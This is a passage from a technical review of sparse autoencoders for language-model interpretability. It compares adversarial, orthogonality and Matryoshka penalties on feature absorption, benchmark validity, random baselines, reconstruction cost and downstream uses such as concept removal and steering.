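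Gradient penalties remain standard in GANs, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) applies them at both real and generated samples. They have no direct equivalent here because they limit the slope of the discriminator's output, and Levinson's SAE never uses the meta-SAE's slope. The reconstruction loss and the meta-SAE's own regression loss already provide damping. If that damping is too weak, lowering $\lambda_2$ is the simpler fix.

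The evidence on optimisers is more transferable. Huang and colleagues trained their GAN without momentum, and Acuna and colleagues found momentum harmful in a game with an anchor, so Adam without momentum is worth testing. Acuna and colleagues also used a second-order Runge–Kutta method, which averages the current gradient with the gradient after a trial step. This raised accuracy from 71.7% to 73.8% on a task that transfers from renderings to photographs. Such methods more closely follow the path that infinitely small steps would take, so they can prevent cycles caused by large steps, but not the cycle in the second row of the table.

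Stronger adversaries, or more of them, make training riskier. When Elazar and Goldberg used five adversaries at once, the new classifier's accuracy fell from 56% to 54.8%, but the sentiment classifier learned nothing for the first five epochs. With ten adversaries, the sentiment classifier never learned. Restarting the adversary at intervals did not help.

The local theory also suggests starting from trained networks. Levinson trains both networks together, so the meta-SAE first learns from a dictionary that has hardly formed. A researcher could instead train a solo SAE, fully train a meta-SAE on it, and then raise $\lambda_2$ gradually, holding it fixed if the decoder directions begin to oscillate. This would place the pair closer to an equilibrium, where the convergence results are most relevant, and would show the value of $\lambda_2$ at which each latent starts to move.

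## What the gains are worth against their costs

Even if an SAE and its adversary converge, the latents may not be worth the loss in reconstruction. This is hard to judge because papers on atomic latents use different tests, and several of those tests give good scores to undesirable dictionaries.

### Scores for atomicity

Many of the tests come from SAEBench, a public benchmark from 2025 that runs the same evaluations on any SAE. It covers reconstruction, interpretability, absorption and practical uses such as probing and unlearning.

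SAEBench keeps the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues but identifies absorbing latents differently. The original test switched a latent off and measured the effect on the model's answer. SAEBench measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this method as more reliable across layers. However, the new test no longer checks whether the model uses that contribution.

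A paper's "absorption rate" can be either of the two rates the benchmark reports. Full absorption counts the cases where all the main latents for a letter are nearly inactive and another latent replaces them, while mean absorption also includes partial replacement.

An SAE can also lower its absorption rate by failing to learn specific features. If it has no latent for "short", nothing can absorb "starts with S" on that word. The rate is an average over only 26 spelling features, and it varies by letter. In an ordinary SAE that Jin and colleagues examined, it was below 0.1 for Q, J and X, and tended to be somewhat higher for common letters. Absorption also occurs outside spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) tested ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, and the best standard SAE in its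 comparison still had a mean absorption of 46%.

Two other scores, the average highest cosine similarity and the composition rate, use only the decoder directions. The composition rate is the share of the directions' variance that a newly trained meta-SAE explains. OrtSAE trains directly on the first score, so a low value shows only that the optimiser worked. Random directions do even better on both. For 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the average highest similarity is about 0.09, compared with 0.104 for OrtSAE and 0.099 for C²R. A meta-SAE of the size Korznikov and colleagues used would explain about 27% of their variance, by a rough estimate, compared with 34% for OrtSAE. These scores are therefore useful only alongside a measure of reconstruction.

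The scores can also rank SAEs in opposite orders. On Llama 3 8B, Korznikov and colleagues included an older type of SAE with an L1 penalty. It was more atomic than BatchTopK by composition rate (0.413 against 0.461), but worse by average highest similarity (0.517 against 0.327) and absorption rate (0.490 against 0.148).

### Interpretability and sensitivity

SAEBench's interpretability score is the accuracy of a language model that is given a description of a latent and predicts which new passages activate it. Jin and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of three people on 30 latents. The predictions agreed 97% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. This is good evidence that the model can replace a human judge, but it does not show that a high score means a good latent.

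In one ablation, the variant of C²R that penalised neighbouring latents regardless of similarity had the highest interpretability score in the comparison, 0.987, but by far the worst score for preserving the model's predictions, 0.844. This suggests that a dictionary can consist of easily described latents and still leave out much of what the model's predictions depend on.

The score also favours units that a single phrase can describe. In *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025), latents can have negative activations, so one latent can be positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Zhu and colleagues report better interpretability than for TopK, but Jin and colleagues measured 0.68 for AbsTopK and 0.88 for TopK. In Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA, each unit is a group of up to six directions. SASA scored 83%, compared with 86% to 88% for standard SAEs. They suggest that one description fits a group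 less well because the group covers several related values.

Sensitivity measures the opposite failure, where a latent with a clear meaning does not fire when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked for ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. The test does not require a list of concepts or a description of the latent.

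In a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passage quality probably doesn't explain these failures, because human raters judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

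Sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs. Its correlation with a latent's highest cosine similarity was only 0.06, so there is little reason to expect that pushing directions apart will make latents fire more reliably. However, the test excludes rare latents and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of latents in the widest SAEs. Levinson and the OrtSAE and C²R papers do not report sensitivity.

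### Tests against random baselines

If a nearly random SAE does as well on a test as a trained one, the test cannot measure what the trained SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by the team behind OrtSAE, compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and the third had decoder directions that could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A dash marks a missing figure in this table and the next.

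| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Fully trained | Directions near random | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 = 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK, L0 = 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | — | — |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 = 225) | 0.70 | — | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts, RAVEL (BatchTopK, various L0) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

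The probing result is the most damaging because, with 73,728 random directions to choose from, some latent will probably track any common concept well enough. A probe that uses the best latent therefore cannot show that the SAE found the concept.

The other results are less conclusive. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, so it has considerable room to learn. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing others, such as moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The score averages the success rate for the intended change with the rate at which other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. Truly random directions improve on that baseline by at most about half as much as trained ones.

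In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, so these scores cannot show that an SAE has found features the model computes. Heap and colleagues recommend routine use of random baselines, along with measures of how abstract the features are.

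*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares each latent with its own "knockoff", an artificial copy of its activity that keeps its correlations with other latents but carries no extra information about the labels. A latent passes if it helps a classifier clearly more than its knockoff does. When the task was to predict whether a film review was positive, 129 of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M passed, at a target of no more than 10% false discoveries. The other 75% may represent things unrelated to sentiment, though Enkhbayar calls them noise or spurious correlations. The knockoffs assume a bell-shaped distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero, so the 10% limit may not hold exactly.

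These baselines mainly undermine claims based on interpretability, probing or reconstruction alone, and none of them tests absorption. A near-random dictionary scores within 0.02 of a trained one on interpretability, so a gain of that size from a new penalty is weak evidence of better features. Levinson's fuzzing gain is smaller still, at less than one percentage point of accuracy, although it comes from a different test.

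### The costs side by side

The next table compares each method with an ordinary SAE from the same study at the same L0. "Harm to predictions" is the change in the damage the SAE does to the language model's output. Damage is the added loss in Levinson's study, and the shortfall from a perfect prediction score in the studies by Jin and colleagues and by Dalili and Mahdavi.

| Method | Model and L0 | Harm to predictions | Training time | Absorption | Composition rate | Interpretability |
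|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint SAE | GPT-2 large, 64 | +24% | — | — | — | 0.230 → 0.248 (fuzzing) |
| OrtSAE | Gemma 2 2B, 100 | +2% | +4% to 11% | 0.191 → 0.082 | 0.490 → 0.340 (L0 = 70) | 0.931 → 0.930 |
| C²R | Gemma 2 2B, 100 | −2% | slightly above OrtSAE | 0.191 → 0.066 | — | 0.931 → 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, 100 | +6% | +15% to 50% | 0.191 → 0.036 | 0.490 → 0.349 (L0 = 70) | 0.931 → 0.931 |
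| SASA | GPT-2 small, 120 | more than four times | — | 0.214 → 0.087 | — | 0.877 → 0.832 |
| Token masking, added to Matryoshka | Gemma 2 2B, 20 | — | — | 90.8 → 94.6 (higher is better) | — | — |

The three middle rows are the most comparable, since Jin and colleagues trained those SAEs on the same data with five seeds each. The exception is the composition rates, which come from Korznikov and colleagues' experiments on a different layer. OrtSAE and C²R both reduce absorption, and their effects on predictions are within the variation between seeds. Matryoshka has the lowest absorption but makes predictions worse by a small but real amount. None of the three changes interpretability.

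For Levinson's joint SAE, the cost is clear, but there is no absorption or composition rate to set against it.

The percentages in the abstracts measure different things, so it would be wrong to rank the methods by them. The joint SAE's 7.5% is a drop in co-firing. OrtSAE's 65% is a drop in absorption, and its 15% is a drop in a composition rate that would stay near 0.27 even for random directions.

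Percentage reductions can also mislead when the same measure is compared across models. C²R reduced the absorption rate by 76% on Qwen3 8B, from 0.0074 to 0.0018, and by 66% on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.191 to 0.066. The absolute drop was more than 20 times as large on Gemma, even though the percentage was smaller.

The ranking of the methods can also change between models. Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, but when Dalili and Mahdavi trained three standard designs on GPT-2 small, including these two, BatchTopK had the lowest full absorption. A fair comparison would require training all the methods on the same model, at several L0 values and with several seeds.

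### How 0.6 points becomes a quarter

A large increase in the damage an SAE does can look small when it is reported as cross-entropy overhead. Levinson reports a rise from 2.5% to 3.1% of GPT-2's loss, which is only 0.6 percentage points but adds 24% to the damage the solo SAE already does (0.6/2.5). Levinson's results table gives the solo overhead as 2.4%, which would make the increase 29%.

The adversarial penalty's 24% increase in added loss can be expressed as an equivalent reduction in L0. Korznikov and colleagues found that an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B added 0.109 nats to the model's loss at an L0 of 40 and 0.078 at an L0 of 70. By interpolation, this increase is equivalent to reducing L0 from 70 to about 49. If GPT-2 large behaves similarly, the adversarial penalty increases loss as much as removing nearly a third of the active latents would.

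Similarly, scores near 100% make large relative increases in loss look small. SASA preserves 98.7% of the model's predictive performance and BatchTopK preserves 99.7%. They differ by only one percentage point, but SASA loses more than four times as much (1.3% versus 0.3%).

### Removing a concept

Atomic latents have shown the clearest practical benefit in removing concepts. SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a person's profession. The tester switches off the latents most related to gender, and the score is roughly the share of the lost accuracy that this restores. Absorption should matter here, because switching off a general gender latent doesn't remove the gender information in more specific latents.

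| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, L0 = 100 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, L0 = 70 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20, L0 = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | — | 0.371 / 0.144 | 0.490 / 0.060 |
| TopK | 0.268 / 0.048 | — | — |
| BatchTopK | 0.191 / 0.035 | 0.220 / 0.308 | 0.148 / 0.103 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 / 0.086 | 0.095 / 0.322 | 0.070 / 0.151 |
| C²R | 0.066 / 0.105 | — | — |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 / 0.117 | 0.015 / 0.385 | 0.022 / 0.191 |

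Each cell gives the absorption rate, then the SCR score. The first column comes from Jin and colleagues and the other two from Korznikov and colleagues. Within each column, SAEs with less absorption have higher SCR scores, except for TopK and BatchTopK in the first. The geometric scores predict SCR less well. At layer 20 of both models, OrtSAE had a lower composition rate and average highest similarity than Matryoshka, but also a lower SCR score.

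This pattern supports the case for reducing absorption, but the SAEs also differ in other ways. A better test would vary only the strength of one penalty. Jin and colleagues trained such a series but do not report SCR scores for it. The absolute gains are also modest. At layer 12, C²R restored about 10% of the lost accuracy and BatchTopK about 4%.

A related test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the latents for one class and checks whether a classifier gets worse at that class and no other. The score was 0.005 for BatchTopK, 0.006 for OrtSAE, 0.023 for C²R and 0.037 for Matryoshka. C²R's score is about five times BatchTopK's, but accuracy on the chosen class fell by only about two percentage points more than on the others.

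### Probing, steering and other uses

Korznikov and colleagues found no clear difference between OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka in probing or in editing facts with RAVEL. Jin and colleagues also found no clear change in RAVEL scores with C²R. These null results count against broad claims that atomic latents are more useful. But they are weak evidence about atomicity itself, because near-random dictionaries score nearly as well as learned ones on these tests. The tests are therefore unlikely to detect whether a latent represents "blue square" or just "blue".

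In a more demanding probe, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the unit that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and used its activations to predict which member was present. One SASA group of six directions gave 86% accuracy, while BatchTopK, the best standard SAE, reached 69% with up to six latents. The benefit comes from keeping related values together, which is almost the opposite of splitting latents into parts.

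Researchers still dispute whether SAEs are a good tool for steering. Zhu and colleagues cite studies in which a simpler supervised method, difference in means, steered models better. That method subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. Zhu and colleagues report that AbsTopK matches or beats this method, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) likewise argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

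Evidence on atomicity and steering is scarcer. Miller and colleagues found that perpendicular latents made it easier to swap one name for another, but the language model had been fine-tuned around the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi steered an unmodified Mistral 7B by adding a SASA group's direction for months, which raised the probability of a month name from 6% to 79%. Directions from other groups and random directions raised it to at most 8%. This shows that the groups affect the model, but not that they steer better than ordinary latents. Levinson gives steering as a reason to want atomic latents but does not test it.

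The papers on the joint SAE, OrtSAE and C²R also don't test unlearning or circuit size, and atomicity could help or hurt with either. A circuit that uses "starts with S" needs fewer latents if one general latent covers every word, but a circuit about Einstein could need six latents instead of one. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, and switching off "German" and "science" to make it forget Einstein would damage much of its other knowledge.

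### When "Einstein" is the better unit

Levinson concedes that representing Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary element. One reason is that replacing this one latent with six uses five more of the 64 latents that Levinson's SAE has available for an average token. That is inefficient if the model often refers to Einstein and rarely uses the parts separately.

Splitting an Einstein latent into more general ones may also lose what identifies him. Max Planck was a famous German physicist too, so latents for "German", "science" and "prominent figures" could respond to both men in much the same way. The dictionary has to keep something specific to Einstein to distinguish them, and the meta-SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained in 2024 left most of the Einstein direction unexplained.

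Whether a compound or a general latent is better depends on the task. A monitor for mentions of one person needs a compound latent, while a monitor for deception needs a general latent that still fires when deception occurs in a familiar context. A penalty that treats all compounds alike discourages the useful ones too.

When Bussmann first proposed adversarial training, Bloom suggested keeping several levels of description instead of choosing one. Matryoshka SAEs do this with nested dictionaries, and SASA does it with a group for "weekday" whose activations indicate the day. A third option is to train a meta-SAE on an ordinary SAE afterwards, which leaves the original SAE and its reconstruction unchanged.

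The meta-SAE could even repair some absorption. If $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is the weight of meta-latent $j$ in its decoder direction, the total strength of meta-latent $j$ on an input is

$$s_j = \sum_i z_i\, m_{ij}$$

In the earlier example, the "short" latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$ and has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on "starts with S", so $s_j$ is 1, the same as on other words starting with S, even though the general latent does not fire. In practice, the result would only be as good as the meta-SAE, and the same sum would also register a small amount of "words starting with E" in every mention of Einstein. The first-letter task would be an easy way to test whether these totals detect features more reliably than the latents of an SAE trained with a penalty.
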